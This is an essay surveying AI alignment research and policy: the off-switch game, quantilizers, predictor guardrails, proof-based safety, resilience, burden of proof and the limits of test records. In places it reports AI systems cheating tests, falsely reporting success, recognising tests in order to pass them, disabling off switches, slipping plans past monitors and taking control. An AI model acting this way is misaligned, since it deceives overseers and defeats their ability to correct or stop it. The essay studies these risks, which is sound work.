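Anthropic does not appear to have said since then which scenario holds. An employee who answered questions about the plan declined to give official probabilities, but said the average view inside the company was spread almost evenly across the scenarios, with little evidence either way. Staff statements from 2026 don't suggest that the company has ruled out the harder scenarios. According to Fortune (2026), Hubinger said in September that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. His colleague Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, said that researchers only have methods that can "nudge" AI systems.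 Scientific American reported that in June the company said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development so that alignment research could keep up.

### Why a portfolio doesn't settle whether to scale

Critics of the plan object that the scenarios call for opposite actions. Building more powerful models quickly is fairly harmless in an optimistic world but dangerous in a pessimistic one. A company can fund several kinds of research at once, but it has to choose whether to train a more powerful model.

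Anthropic argued for training large models because the most serious safety problems may appear only when AI is near human level, and because some safety methods, such as debate, work only on large models. It admitted that this research could speed up the development of dangerous technology.

The trade-off is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose that training frontier models raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 10 percentage points in the intermediate scenario, because researchers learn more. Suppose also that it lowers the chance by 20 points in the pessimistic scenario, because the world has less time to stop, and changes nothing in the optimistic one. If the three scenarios are equally likely, training these models lowers the overall chance by about 3.3 points. It raises the chance only if the intermediate scenario is more than twice as likely as the pessimistic one.

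Anthropic could reply that 20 points is too many, since rivals would build the models anyway. That may be right, but then the argument for scaling depends on a claim about rivals, and the portfolio adds nothing to it. Critics also complain that spreading belief evenly across scenarios can excuse any choice. If scaling looks bad in one scenario, its defenders can always point to another. They can even defend it in the pessimistic scenario as a way to gather evidence for raising the alarm, though the critics thought Anthropic had said too little about how that would work.

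### Worley's preference for rejecting too much

Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, takes almost the opposite approach. Other things being equal, Worley would rather reject an alignment method that would have worked (a false negative) than accept one that will fail (a false positive), because a false negative delays the benefits of AI while a false positive could be catastrophic.

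Relying on fewer assumptions can reduce false positives. If a method needs five independent assumptions and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Some assumptions are unavoidable, though, and nobody can check them in advance. Among these, Worley recommends choosing whichever would do the least damage if wrong.

In Worley's example about ethics, an AI believes that moral facts exist and that the Golden Rule is one of them. Alice wants to be the only person eating cake and Bob wants to be the only person eating pie, so both could have their wish. But the AI reasons that Alice wants other people not to eat cake, so under the Golden Rule she should not eat it either, and it denies Bob his pie on the same grounds. If there are no moral facts, it has made both of them worse off for nothing. Worley prefers an AI that leaves open whether moral facts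 exist. It could start from norms that Alice and Bob share, such as fairness, and revise them if it learned more.

The rule is harder to apply to the question of whether an AI has a mind. Worley recommends assuming that it does, although assuming that it doesn't looks safer. Methods that adjust an AI's algorithm or behaviour should work whether or not it is conscious, while methods that try to engage with its understanding fail if it has no mind. Worley's reason is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. In colonial Hanoi, for example, officials paid a bounty for rat tails, so rat catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go to breed. Worley expects measures of alignment to fail in the same way when developers keep whichever changes make an AI look most aligned.

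This step is not very convincing, because people who tried to reason with a conscious AI would also have to judge from its answers whether they had succeeded, and those answers could mislead them in the same way. The step does show that Worley's preference has a limit. Rejecting every method leaves nothing to use, so at some point a riskier method with a real chance of working is better than a safer one with almost none.

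### How likely a method must be to work

Worley gives no figure for that point, but we can derive one from the costs of the two mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a method works, *F* the cost of accepting one that fails, and *R* the cost of rejecting one that would have worked. Accepting the method has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *p* × *R*. Accepting is better when

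(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *R*, which means *p* > *F*/(*F* + *R*).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that relying on a method that fails does 1,000 units of harm and rejecting one that works does 10. Relying on the method then does less expected harm only if the probability that it works is above 1,000/1,010, or about 99%. If rejecting a working method does 500 units of harm, because rivals go ahead anyway with something worse, the threshold falls to 1,000/1,500, or about 67%.

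The second figure is based on the assumption that rejecting a method that would have failed causes no loss. But if rivals go ahead regardless, their recklessness also harms a developer who was right to reject it. If rejection leads to a loss of 500 either way, accepting is better when (1 − *p*) × 1,000 is less than 500, so *p* only has to exceed 50%.

So the same method, with the same evidence behind it, can be acceptable in a race but far too risky when developers coordinate. A company that wants to deploy therefore has a reason to exaggerate *R*, and governments have a reason to lower *R* by restraining the company's rivals. The bar also determines how much evidence is enough. Someone who is 80% confident in a method already meets a 67% bar. To reach 99%, they would need to see the method pass a test that a sound method is about 25 times as likely to pass as an unsound one.

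A funder need not ignore methods below the bar. Worley applies the preference to research programmes as well as to finished methods, but a programme with a 10% chance of success may be well worth studying, provided that nobody relies on it when deploying a system. The danger is that people who have spent years on a method may come to trust it more than the evidence justifies.

### Leike's bet on AI researchers

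In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues that a human-level AI alignment researcher is close. During 2025, Claude took over almost all of the team's coding, most of the reading of test transcripts and many routine experiments. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants.

The AI's weak point is judgement, such as knowing which ideas are worth trying. Leike would work around this by focusing on problems where people can measure progress. The AI could also try many ideas, discard the poor ones and repeat the most interesting experiments several times. Leike expects large gains from automating the engineering even if the AI never learns good judgement, because judgement calls take up only a small part of the team's time.

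A reader replies that the whole job involves judgement. An AI that writes the code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns are worth reporting, so a subtle weakness in its judgement could affect every stage of the work.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) develop this argument more fully in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, without assuming that any AI sabotages the research. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being examined that it is in a test. More capable models can still do bad work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

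The most serious problem is that related AI systems that do research may make the same errors. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI that writes ten papers, each giving evidence that the AI's successor is safe. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, they are much weaker evidence than they seem.

Suppose, for illustration, that a safe system always gets a reassuring result, a dangerous one does so half the time, and the reader starts out thinking the system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous.

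- If the papers are independent, a dangerous system would get ten reassuring results about once in 1,000 tries, and the risk falls to 0.1%.
- If they all stand or fall together, ten papers are worth one, and the risk is still 33%.
- If there is a 10% chance that they stand or fall together, the risk is about 5%.

If the papers are independent, the reader can be more than 99% confident that the system is safe. Even a small chance that they share a flaw rules out that level of confidence, and repeating the experiments with copies of the same AI would not help. Using models from different companies would help somewhat, but not if the reviewers accept the same mistaken theory.

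Human scientists share errors too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an invisible medium carried light, and the field later gave up the idea after new experiments and theory. Irving doubts that alignment researchers can count on correcting their errors later. He told 80,000 Hours that a mistake in making an AI more capable produces a weak model, which developers eventually notice and fix, but a mistake in aligning one could produce a model that takes over, leaving them no chance to try again.

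### Irving's wider mix

Irving, a co-author of that paper, is making a different bet at Resolution. Clark (2026) reported in June, in *Import AI 461*, that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the alignment group Timaeus had founded the organization under the name Sequent. It has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs.

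Resolution's founders think safety research at the big laboratories has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. They plan to pursue several lines of research at once, "all of which could fail". These include theories of how neural networks learn, methods for overseeing stronger systems, and the study of personas, which are clusters of traits that models pick up from human writing.

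Irving describes the aim as "buying the future", or learning about superintelligence before anyone has built it. The laboratories do this by studying their most advanced model, which still predates the change he fears. Resolution will also use small experiments, each designed to reproduce one obstacle expected later, and mathematical models of systems that don't exist yet. One such obstacle is obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find. Researchers can already state that problem mathematically.

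Another project would simplify training. Developers have a model generate data, train on the data and repeat, perhaps in thousands of different ways. Irving would like a toy version with a single loop. It would have to reproduce known surprises, such as models that began to praise dictators after learning to write insecure code. If it did, researchers could use it to work out which training methods preserve good traits and which destroy them.

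Resolution hopes to prove that some training methods become acceptably safe with enough data and time, but only under simplifying assumptions, and it does not aim to prove this for real neural networks. Irving thinks superintelligence is most likely to arrive within two or three years, which leaves little time for this work. That is partly why Resolution is investing heavily in AI systems that do research. It disagrees with Leike more about how to check these systems' work than about whether to use them. Computers can filter out invalid proofs, a check that most experiments lack, but they can't verify that a theorem describes the system someone is about to deploy.

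Irving would not put everything into one line of research even if time were running out, because each extra dollar in the same area usually achieves less. In an invented example, the first $20 million spent on any line gives a 10% chance of an important result, and the next three lots of $20 million add 4, 2 and 1 percentage points. Putting $80 million into one line then gives a 17% chance. Dividing it equally among four independent lines gives 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. But if the four succeed or fail together, the chance is only 10%, lower than from funding a single line. A portfolio that relies on the same AI researchers throughout may be less diverse than its topics suggest.

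### What should move effort

A result is a reason to change course only if it was more likely under one view of the problem than another. Better audit scores for current models are weak evidence by that standard. Leike expected them, and Irving can accept them without changing his mind because he worries about systems that people can no longer supervise.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest more informative experiments. Researchers could give AI agents the notes from a human project that ended after the agents' training cutoff, and see whether they reach the conclusions that turned out to be right. Or one team could have an AI hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. If the agents judged well and the reviewers caught nearly all the errors, Leike's bet would deserve more money and more trust. If errors kept getting through, effort should move to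 oversight and theory before anyone hands more of the research to AI. Trust should rise more slowly than funding, since reviewers who miss one error in 20 would still have about an 8% chance of catching all 50 planted errors.

Hubinger wants researchers to build models with known versions of the hard problems, especially the power-seeking that long tasks might teach. If an automated method removed one of these flaws without being told what it was, that would be much better evidence for Leike's view than another improvement on a flaw that everyone can already measure. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger also argues that people have to keep working on the hard problems themselves, because otherwise they won't know what to ask of an automated researcher or how to judge its answers.

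Funding for theoretical research should depend on whether it makes testable predictions. If a toy model implies that one training method will fail and another will work, and experiments on increasingly large systems confirm this, developers have a reason to switch to the second method even if it is slower. If several years of theory predicted nothing about real networks, the money would be better spent on experiments.

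Some results should move effort out of technical research. Irving wants his staff to celebrate a proof that alignment is hard as much as a success, just as complexity theorists value results that explain why P versus NP is hard to solve. If separate lines of research kept meeting the same obstacle, that would be evidence that alignment is hard and a reason to put more effort into slowing AI development. Some researchers already hold that view. The announcement *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* ranks work to delay or stop the race to superintelligence above most technical safety work, including the team's own, which is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon.

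## Precautions that still help if the AI's values are wrong

Superintelligence may arrive before any line of alignment research has succeeded. One precaution is to delay it. Others try to limit the harm an AI can do even if its developers have given it the wrong values. These still depend on developers getting something right, but usually something simpler than the whole of human values.

### An AI that is unsure what people want

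An off switch is the obvious precaution, but an AI with a fixed goal has a reason to disable it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a design that removes this reason. In their model, a robot considering an action has three options: act at once, so that nobody can stop it; switch itself off; or propose the action and wait for a person to approve it or press the switch. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it doesn't know how good the action would be for them.

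Suppose, with invented numbers, that the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1. Acting at once has an expected value of

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5.

If the robot waits and the person never makes a mistake, the person approves the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if a person decides faultlessly whether to switch a robot off, the robot never does worse by leaving the switch alone and waiting for that decision than by acting, and it does strictly better whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot with that uncertainty treats someone reaching for the switch as evidence that the action was a mistake.

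Real people do make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.1 × 40 × *e* = 9 − 13*e*,

which is more than 5 only if *e* is below 4/13, or about 31%. That leaves a lot of room for human error, but the room shrinks as the robot becomes surer of itself.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless person | Human error rate above which waiting stops paying |
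|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 9 | 31% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 9.9 | 3.9% |
| 99.9% | 9.95 | 9.99 | 0.4% |

Sometimes people would want this. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch. But the last column also shows the main objection to the design. A robot that watches people becomes more certain of what they want, and once it has learned all it can, it has little reason to defer to anyone who might be wrong. If it can foresee reaching that point, it also has a reason to avoid being switched off now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. In their model, the robot can learn about the goal only from the person's decision. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself.

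A robot that acts on what it has learned about people's wishes does no harm if it has learned them correctly. Whether it learns them correctly depends on its starting assumptions about how behaviour reveals wishes, which developers have to supply. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), named after the formal theory behind the off-switch game, examines robots that ignore the switch because of a sign error in how they represent the reward, and argues that many other modelling mistakes could have the same effect. Spizzirri raises a deeper version of the problem, which is that the robot is unsure which utility function people have but assumes they have one. If Berlin was right about values, no such function exists.

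*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a small chance of human error can make it better for an AI to act without asking. In its example, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the hotel could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects what she wants. But if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer is misleading, perhaps because she is lying or deceiving herself, Rob does better by booking without asking. A hotel booking hardly matters, but an equally confident AI could use the same reasoning to carry out a climate plan that permanently turns the sky orange.

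The theorem assumes an AI that maximizes expected value. Neth also found that an AI built to be more cautious, by giving extra weight to worst cases, may refuse free information because the information could mislead it, and then it has less reason to consult anyone.

In the original game the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption. In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. Only the assistant knows whether the code suits the old or the new version of the operating system, and only the user knows which version the computer runs. The four combinations are equally likely, and these are the results of running the code:

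| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on the old version and approve on the new one, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, the average payoff rises to 1.75. So a perfectly rational user does better with a loyal assistant that sometimes acts without asking. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that knows everything the user knows never needs to ask. They also found cases in which giving the user more information makes the assistant defer less.

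This is a problem for anyone overseeing a superintelligence, because it would know much that they don't. A loyal system and a disloyal one might both skip the question, so the overseers could not tell which they had.

Researchers have since made the approach practical on a larger scale. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes Assistance Zero, a method that gave effective help in the building game Minecraft despite uncertainty about which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals to serve. This is progress on acting usefully without a fixed objective, but it doesn't test whether an AI would accept being shut down. *The Oversight Game* also describes an alternative by Nayebi that doesn't rely on uncertainty. It ranks the AI's aims so strictly that no gain on a lower one can make up for a loss on a higher one, and Nayebi proves that an AI with such aims meets formal criteria for accepting correction.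 Learning can't weaken this ranking, but developers would still have to get it into a trained network, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

### Choosing from what people ordinarily do

Mickey's broom flooded the room because it always took the action with the highest score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes a proposal by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there, for a quantilizer, an agent that doesn't always take the highest-scoring action. It starts from a collection of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It then ranks them by score and picks at random from the best fraction *q*.

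Suppose a person doing a job is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans. One plan would be disastrous, but it scores highest because the score leaves something out.

| Who chooses | Chance of choosing the disaster |
|---|---|
| A person | 0.1% |
| A quantilizer with *q* = 10% | 1% |
| A quantilizer with *q* = 1% | 10% |
| A maximizer | 100% |

Restricting the choice to the best 10% of plans makes each remaining plan ten times as likely as before, so expected harm can rise to at most ten times its ordinary level. If the choice is restricted to the best fraction *q*, the limit is 1/*q* times the ordinary level. Developers don't need to know what the harms are, so the method can help when they have left something important out of the score. Taylor proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit expected harm in this way.

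The protection depends on people already being able to do the task. If only one human plan in a million would achieve what the developers want, *q* has to be around one in a million for the quantilizer to reliably find such a plan. The bound then allows a million times the ordinary harm. This rules out safely using a quantilizer for much of what people hope to get from superintelligence.

MIRI reports that quantilizers also behave poorly when they make repeated choices. For example, a harmful scheme might need ten unusual steps in a row, which a person would carry out by chance once in a trillion attempts. With *q* = 10% at every step, each step can become ten times as likely, so the whole scheme can become ten billion times as likely, raising its probability to 1 in 100.

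Another worry is that an agent satisfied with a good enough result might get it by building a maximizer. MIRI expects a quantilizer to avoid this if people rarely build maximizers. But *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its own method when it improves itself or builds another agent. A system that imitates AI researchers also wouldn't meet MIRI's condition, because building powerful optimizers is a normal part of their work.

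Developers already do something loosely similar when they train a model on human feedback, usually by including a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. The penalty limits the average change, but it doesn't cap how much more likely any one bad action can become, so it doesn't provide Taylor's bound.

### A predictor that can block an agent

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own in the world and only estimates how likely things are. It could serve as a guardrail for an AI that does act. When the agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that it will lead to harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if that probability is above a set threshold. The agent's values could be wrong without causing disaster, as long as the estimates are good and the agent can't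 get around the block.

The estimates will sometimes be uncertain, and Bengio (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, suggests how to be cautious about them. Imagine a committee in which each member holds a different theory of how the world works. In an invented case, the members' predictions of harm from some action are:

- 0.1% from a theory that is 70% likely to be correct;
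- 0.5% from a theory that is 25% likely to be correct;
- 30% from a theory that is 5% likely to be correct.

The weighted average is about 1.7%, so a guardrail with a threshold of 5% would allow the action. But the correct theory may be in the minority. If the guardrail instead uses the highest prediction on the committee, 30%, it blocks the action. The true probability can't be higher than 30% as long as one of the theories is correct.

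If the guardrail considers enough theories, at least one will predict disaster from any action. The guardrail therefore has to exclude theories that the evidence has made implausible, and the threshold for exclusion will determine much of what it blocks. The guarantee also fails if every theory omits the same mechanism. For example, none of the nineteenth-century physicists Kelvin could have consulted about the age of the Earth would have mentioned radioactivity.

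Someone also has to define harm. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), the designers name a harmful event, and their definition doesn't have to be perfect. The system withholds a prediction if giving it would raise the odds of that event too much compared with staying silent. Suppose the event has a 1% chance if the system stays silent and a 3% chance if it answers. Answering would roughly triple the odds, from 1:99 to 3:97, so a system allowed to double them at most would withhold the prediction. Because the limit applies to the increase in the odds, the system can still answer questions when the world is already dangerous.

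Silence can be harmful too, for instance if doctors need an answer during an epidemic. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* leaves the threshold for such cases to separate analysis. It adds that an agent needs a conservative default for when the guardrail rejects its plan. Such a default is easy to provide for a chatbot, which can refuse to reply, but much harder for an AI flying an aircraft.

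The threshold is still a value judgement, as Duffey objects, but it is a much smaller one than a full account of human values, and people who disagree about justice could agree on a limit for the risk of extinction. A more practical difficulty is that the guardrail would have to limit the total risk from everything the agent does over the whole period of use. With a threshold of one in 10,000 per action, an agent could take 10,000 actions that each carry almost that much independent risk, and the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%.

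The guardrail can also fail if the agent is far more capable than the predictor. Such an agent could propose a plan whose harm the predictor can't detect, much as the dishonest debater in Barnes's experiments hid a flaw that neither side could find.

Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build such a system. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it started with $40 million from philanthropic backers. In July 2026, Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* reported a formal safety case for a guardrail of this kind. In November, Be Giant still described the honest AI as something researchers were building, so the support for it so far seems to come mainly from theorems. The obvious next test is to have people and capable AI agents try to get a harmful plan past a working guardrail.

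### Proofs about a model of the world

Guaranteed Safe AI, which Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, aims for a proof where the Scientist AI offers an estimate.

In an invented example, the specification is that the water in a reservoir must never rise above ten metres. The world model describes the reservoir, its gates and the rivers that feed it, and assumes that at most 500 cubic metres of water flow in each second. An AI writes a program to operate the gates and a proof that the level stays below ten metres under every inflow the model allows. The verifier checks the proof, and the operators run the program only if the proof is correct. They don't need to know anything about the AI's values, because even a hostile AI can't make a false proof pass a sound verifier.

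Then a storm brings 700 cubic metres of water a second, and the reservoir overflows. The proof was correct only under the assumption that no such storm would occur.

When a risk estimate is very low, the chance of a mistake in the model behind it can matter far more than the estimate itself. Better automated proving would make verification easier but would not make the model more accurate.

Großmann considers it a strong assumption that the world model is accurate enough, especially in open environments that keep changing. The approach looks most promising for systems such as the reservoir, where engineers understand the physics and the AI controls only a few gates. It looks least promising for an AI that advises governments, because its developers would need to model how people and institutions respond to advice, and the advice itself could make that model out of date.

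### Making society harder to break

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a "normal technology", whose effects depend on the people and institutions that use it. If that is right, those institutions can provide much of the protection, whatever happens inside the models. Großmann agrees with them about the role of institutions but thinks institutions will also change in response to AI, and that these changes will create new risks.

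Much of Großmann's argument concerns harm that better values in each AI would not prevent. In a 2026 experiment, Shen and colleagues compared AI agents working alone with organizations of agents, all built from models trained to follow Claude's constitution. The organizations achieved business goals better but did worse on ethical criteria. In another example, a small group of hackers would normally give up on an unfamiliar computer system, but an AI explains how the system is built, interprets its logs and adapts some code. Each request is permissible, but together the answers make the break-in possible.

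Feedback can also turn reasonable decisions into a bad result. When police use a program that sends more officers wherever they have recorded more crime, the extra officers record still more crime there, and the program sends even more officers. This can happen even if every record is accurate. Other institutions have relied on hundreds of legal filings or public comments being a lot of work to write, and AI removes that work.

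Großmann wants society to keep monitoring what AI does after release instead of relying on one-time certification. Developers and institutions should prepare to respond together, for example if agents start to flood a public submission system, and whoever deploys an agent should remain identifiable and accountable for it. Where agents share memory or computing power, researchers could test whether rules, sanctions and repair mechanisms prevent overuse. Van Lier and colleagues similarly say that for robots that keep learning, the risk that remains after every precaution should be limited and justified, and people should be able to revise their assessment of it.

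Governments can start on these measures without settling how hard alignment is. But monitoring finds harm only after it has begun, and repair requires people who are still able to do it. The case for resilience therefore depends on society surviving the failures. It is persuasive for a flood of fake filings, but much less so for an AI that takes permanent control.

Großmann replies that nobody can neatly separate catastrophic risks from ordinary ones in advance, since small changes can interact and cross thresholds. This is a good reason to take ordinary harms seriously, but it doesn't show that resilience would stop a sudden, deliberate takeover. Resilience might still make a takeover harder, because an AI that needed to steal money or break into laboratories would have fewer opportunities if banks and laboratories had better security. How much that helps depends on how far the AI outmatches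 the defenders. Resilience therefore seems worthwhile on any view of the risk, but it can't by itself justify building a system whose failure might be permanent.

### When a safety measure makes the failure worse

Suppose you are certain that a rock climber is going to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks you for chalk to improve her grip. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, a paper subtitled *A Climb to Armageddon?*, say you should refuse. With the chalk she will get higher before she falls, and instead of breaking a few bones she may die. They argue that AI safety measures could work like the chalk:

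1. AI will eventually fail badly, in an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures let AI become more powerful before that first failure.
4. We shouldn't do things that we expect to make the outcome worse.

It follows that we shouldn't adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, and ask anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to say which premise is false. They don't apply the argument to sterilizing surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

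The argument holds even if failure isn't certain. Suppose, with invented figures, that a failure now would do 100 units of harm, and that a safety measure would either prevent failure permanently or delay it until it would do 1,000. The measure then reduces expected harm only if it has more than a 90% chance of preventing failure. If the delayed failure would do only 200 units of harm, the chance needs to be more than 50%.

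The people Cappelen and colleagues call "optimists" reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this for three reasons. Every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people or devices. Near-perfect safety requires more and more precision, while destruction requires very little. And even if AI's power to protect kept pace with its power to harm, the balance would fluctuate, and the damage would be greater the later it tipped toward harm.

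This seems to require more of the optimist than it should. A constant 1% risk each year adds up to a 63% chance of failure over a century. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never exceeds 2%, even though no single year is free of risk. The optimist needs the risk to keep falling quickly, and the real disagreement is about whether human fallibility prevents it from falling below a certain level.

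Others accept that AI will fail and want to reduce the harm when it does. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing antivirals against a virus that an AI is about to spread. But they doubt that it can cope with the largest disasters, since it relies on the same fallible people and can't bring back the dead. Mitigation might also make the timing of failure more variable, which can increase the average harm. If harm grows with the square of the number of years before failure, a failure in year 5 does 25 units of harm, but an even chance of failure in year 1 or year 9 does 41 on average. Cappelen and colleagues allow an exception for measures like handles fixed to a rock face, which make a fall less likely and also give the climber something to grab on the way down, so a higher climb may not be worse. Precautions that limit how much damage an AI can do before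 someone stops it are more like these handles than like chalk, which only helps prevent a fall.

Another answer is that the argument is only about the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a terrorist who will attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack much larger, but you should still do it because 2,000 fewer people die. They accept this reasoning for the terrorist but think AI is different, since nobody can be sure that the later disasters will happen anyway. Preventing early accidents could also make the worst one happen sooner, because AI that seems safe attracts more funding.

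They also consider whether a bigger first failure might teach people more, and answer that the same argument would apply again to the next climb. But people can learn from failures that kill far fewer than 10,000 people. The break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody and gave investigators a detailed record of how the agents behaved. People can still learn from such incidents if a measure prevents deaths but leaves the incidents visible.

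Cappelen and colleagues concede that if there is a limit to how bad a failure can get, their argument applies only until AI is powerful enough to reach it. Once an AI could kill everyone, postponing the failure gives people more years to live and more time to prevent it. But they suggest there may be no limit, since an AI could also enslave and torture people.

The argument is most convincing against measures that hide warning signs while developers continue to build more powerful systems. One example is the training on close copies of a test that Kutasov and colleagues warned about, which improved the test score but not the audit results. Developers can avoid the problem by combining a safety measure with a limit on the AI's power, because the third premise is then false. A guardrail would do little to bring on a worse disaster if the developer also agreed not to treat its apparent success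 as a reason to give the AI more authority.

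## Setting the standard of proof and the conditions for stopping

Before anyone relies on a guardrail, an off switch or an AI's own values, somebody has to decide whether the evidence for it is good enough. When the evidence is unclear, a permissive rule lets a developer take the next step unless someone shows that it is dangerous, while a strict rule requires the developer to stop unless someone shows that it is safe.

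### Who has to prove what

Reviewers in the invented case could say only that the risk of catastrophe was between 0.3% and 15%. If society will accept a risk of 1%, the burden of proof alone decides whether the work goes ahead, even though everyone has the same evidence and accepts the same limit. A regulator who has to show that the system is too dangerous will fail, because the risk may be only 0.3%, and the developer goes ahead. If the developer has to show that the system is safe enough, the work stops, because the risk may be 15%.

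Most software can be released unless it is shown to be dangerous, while new medicines must be shown to be safe first. Bengio and colleagues (2024) want the stricter rule for the most powerful AI systems. Tests can demonstrate a dangerous capability but can't reliably rule one out, since a model that doesn't show it in a test may show it in a slightly different setting or after further training. Developers also already know their systems well, while governments may be unable to build enough expertise quickly.

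The main argument for the permissive rule is that nobody can prove a system completely safe, so a strict enough rule would forbid everything and people would lose the benefits. *Altman sets AI's harm threshold as checking moves outward* (Linford, 2026) describes a Politico interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that giving many people access to AI is worth "some bad things happening". People already accept this trade with cars. The trade is reasonable for harms that society can survive and learn from, but the argument doesn't apply to an irreversible loss of control.

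The two rules can therefore apply to different systems. Bengio and colleagues would protect low-risk uses and academic research from heavy procedures, and they point out that a developer can more easily show that a system is safe when its capabilities are limited. Someone who thinks AI will stay weak should expect the strict rule to impose little burden.

The choice would matter less if good evidence arrived in time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

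A government can act too early or too late, but it can usually repeal a bad rule, so acting too early is the smaller mistake when the possible harm is permanent. Governments can also avoid part of this dilemma by deciding now what they will do if certain evidence appears. Bengio and colleagues proposed this in 2024, with strict requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches set milestones and relax if progress slows. In 2025, several companies acted without proof of danger, adding safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

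### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a developer runs *n* tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, and the tests are independent and resemble real use, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is the one for which

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the developer can say that the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. Statisticians call this limit the 95% upper bound. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one test fails.

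Even that rate would mean 1,000 failures a day for a system with a billion uses a day. If each failure is a catastrophe and the developer wants at most a 1% chance of any in a day, the rate has to be below one in 100 billion. Showing this by testing alone would take 300 billion trials without a failure, as many as 300 days of real use. No developer can establish such a low rate by counting failures, so the case for safety has to include some reason why the failure can't happen or can't do much damage.

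The bound also assumes that each test is an independent sample. Three million tests made by rewording 500 scenarios may reveal little more than 500 tests would, and the bound for 500 tests is 3/500, or 0.6%. Retraining restarts the count, because the earlier tests were run on the old model.

A worse problem arises if the tests leave out the situations where the model would fail. Suppose one real use in 1,000 gives the model a chance to do serious harm unnoticed, and it takes 1% of those chances. Its failure rate is then one in 100,000 uses. If the tests contain no such chances, the model will pass all three million, and the developer will report a failure rate at least ten times too low.

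A model that can recognize tests creates the same gap by itself. If it recognizes a share *r* of them and always behaves well when it does, only the others are informative, and the bound becomes

3/(*n* × (1 − *r*)).

If the model recognizes 99% of three million clean tests (*r* = 99%), the upper bound on its failure rate is one in 10,000 instead of one in a million. If it recognizes every test, a clean record provides no bound. The 2026 safety report warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

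OpenAI tries to make its tests more realistic by replaying its staff's sessions with Codex, its coding assistant, to see how a new model behaves. A model should find these replays harder to recognize as tests than invented scenarios. But they cover only the work that people gave to earlier models, and a more capable model may have options that those models lacked.

### Arguments in place of counts

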